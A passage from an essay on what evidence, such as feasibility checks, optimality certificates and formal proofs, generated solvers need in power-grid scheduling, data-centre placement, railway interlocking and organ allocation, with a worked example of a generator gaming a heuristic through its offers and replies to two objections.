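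A relay that disconnects an overloaded power line protects that line, but the power then flows through other lines and may overload them. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the relays to correct bad plans every day.

The solver must not be able to interfere with the protection system. CENELEC requires suppliers to treat all components of a program as having the highest integrity level among them unless they can show that the less critical components cannot interfere with the more critical ones. For instance, a generated optimiser must not change safety data or take up so much processor time that a safety function runs late.

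Outsiders who shape the inputs make average test results much less useful, because they can look for the solver's weak points. Suppose the owner of unit C, in the three-unit example from the first section, notices that the start-cost heuristic always picks the unit with the lowest start cost first. The owner offers to start C for nothing but raises its running cost from 50 to 200 per MWh. At a demand of 100 MW, the heuristic still picks C and then adds B. The plan runs B at 60 MW and C at 40 MW and costs

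$$300 + 60 \times 30 + 40 \times 200 = 10{,}100$$

The cheapest plan still uses A and B and costs 3,500. Tests on past offers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because nobody had made such an offer before. A lower bound would reveal it immediately. The price of 35 from the section on checking answers still gives a bound of 3,300, so the operator would know that the solver's plan might cost about three times as much as necessary.

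### Four deployments

| | Data-centre placement | Day-ahead unit commitment | Railway interlocking configuration | Organ allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Unlikely | Possible, through shortages or overloads | Yes, through collisions | Yes |
| Can the operator undo it? | Usually, by moving the job | Partly, as some stations take hours to start | Not after an accident | Not after surgery |
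| Time to check | Very little | Minutes | Weeks or months | Usually minutes or more |
| Independent protection | The scheduler's own filter | Relays, reserves and grid analysis | Little, as the interlocking is itself the protection | Medical tests, but only for compatibility |
| Timely fallback | The previous rule | An exact solver | Engineers preparing the data | The existing method |
| Outsiders shape inputs | Yes, if customers submit jobs | Yes, through offers | Hardly | Yes, through medical data |
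| Poor answer denies an essential resource | Rarely | Mainly if the solver wrongly reports a shortage | No | Yes |

For data-centre placement, testing and monitoring are enough for a rule that only ranks machines, as long as trusted code such as Borg's filter enforces the constraints. It would also be worth proving that the rule always finishes and returns a number, even for an odd customer request. If the data centre also hosts a critical service, such as emergency calls, its owner should write that service's priority into the filter instead of relying on the rule to favour it.

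In day-ahead unit commitment, every plan should pass a feasibility check before the operator publishes it, preferably with a formally verified checker. The operator also needs a certified lower bound on the minimum cost for each plan, because generators can shape the inputs through their offers and small optimality gaps can raise or lower their earnings.

Before cutting off customers because a solver found no feasible plan, the operator should have a certificate of infeasibility. If the operator can't get one in time, it should at least run a different solver on a separately written statement of the problem. With these checks and an exact solver as a fallback, proving the generated program correct would add little.

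**Railway interlocking configuration.** An interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. Many stations often use the same software, with configuration data that describe each station's tracks, signals and points. A generated solver that prepares these data is a T3 tool, even though it never runs at the station.

The supplier can check the finished data instead of proving the solver correct. A station with 200 possible routes has 19,900 pairs of routes. A simple checker can compare each pair with the track plan and confirm that the data prevent routes that share a piece of track from being in use at the same time. Other properties are harder to check, such as whether a set of points could move under a train after some unusual sequence of events. A formal proof about this one station can cover every such sequence, and the supplier has weeks or months to complete it. A proof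 about the solver would have to cover every station that anyone might ask it to configure.

CENELEC allows suppliers to verify the tool that produces the data instead of the data for each station. That may be worthwhile for a company that configures hundreds of similar stations, but proving the checker correct would usually provide the same benefit more cheaply. In either case, suppliers have to test the data, and normally the complete installation too.

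The evidence required for a solver should depend on which part of the configuration it handles. Putting electronic modules into more cabinets than necessary wastes some of the supplier's money, but leaving out a conflict between two routes could cause trains to collide. The programs of Semmelrock and colleagues, discussed earlier, solve a benchmark inspired by railway configuration, so their results are more relevant to arranging equipment than to proving routes safe.

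Whole-program proof would be appropriate if a language model wrote the software that runs inside the interlocking. That software acts continuously, often without time for outside checks, and few other safeguards would catch its errors. CENELEC would accept static analysis and testing instead, but only as part of a process in which engineers trace each component back to a requirement. Code evolution doesn't follow such a process. CENELEC allows prototype code in the final system only if the code, its development and its documentation all meet the standard, and the same rule would presumably apply to evolved code. A proof would answer the most important technical question, but the supplier would still have to produce the missing documentation.

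**Organ allocation.** The right evidence depends on whether the programme ranks patients or chooses combinations. When one donated kidney becomes available, a waiting-list system can rank the compatible patients by a published formula. For 5,000 patients, a checker can recalculate the scores and confirm in a fraction of a second that no compatible patient ranks above the one selected. There is little reason to use a generated heuristic here. Doctors and the public should choose the formula, because it determines whose need counts most.

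Kidney exchange is a combinatorial problem, so it calls for a certificate of optimality. Suppose four patients have joined with their donors and every possible swap involves patient B. Only one swap can go ahead, because B can receive only one kidney. "Every swap involves B" is therefore a certificate that no plan can include two swaps. When the programme allows only two-way swaps, a short certificate always exists, though it can be more complicated than this one. If three-way swaps are also allowed, the problem becomes NP-hard and certificates may be much longer.

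Laboratory tests and surgeons can catch an incompatible transplant, but not the wrongful omission of a patient, because nobody prepares that patient for surgery. The programme therefore has to check for omissions before it announces a plan. It should also confirm the medical data, since even a perfect solver could produce a bad plan if a hospital exaggerated a patient's need.

The AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure doesn't cover organ allocation. Another high-risk entry covers AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A generated allocation program might fall under that entry, though the same doubt applies about whether the program is an AI system.

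### Two objections

Proving a claim about a solver in low-risk use often costs more than it is worth. If proving a placement rule costs 100,000 dollars and each bad placement wastes one dollar of computing capacity, the proof would have to prevent 100,000 bad placements to pay for itself. The owner might have to pay for another proof after the next round of evolution. The same money could buy better monitoring or a review of the specification.

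The objection to formal verification is weaker for small claims, such as that a short program always stops or never divides by zero. Language models have made these claims much easier to prove, and such faults can take down a service even if a single bad answer does little harm. The objection is also weaker for a checker that serves many solvers, because the proof about the checker still holds when a solver changes.

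Others would object that infrastructure already runs on solvers that nobody has proved correct. Commercial exact solvers schedule power stations, and Euphemia clears Europe's electricity market. If regulators accept these programs without a proof, it may seem unfair to require one for a generated program that does the same job.

One difference is that a newly generated solver has no history of use. If 1,000 customers each run a commercial solver once a day, they complete 3.65 million runs in ten years. If none of those runs failed, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1.2 million. A single operator running a new generated solver once a day would need 10,000 years to collect as much evidence. CENELEC accepts a documented history of successful use as part of the case for a tool.

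However, that comparison makes the commercial solver look better than it is. Its maker releases new versions, customers use it on very different problems, and they may never notice a wrong answer that looks plausible. When a supplier reuses an existing program at SIL 3 or 4, CENELEC still requires them to analyse how it could fail, detect those failures and protect the system from them.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to have a special rule for generated code, but it gives little reason to lower standards. A wrong answer has the same consequences whoever wrote the program. An operator who wants a certificate of infeasibility from a generated solver before cutting off customers should want one from a commercial solver too.
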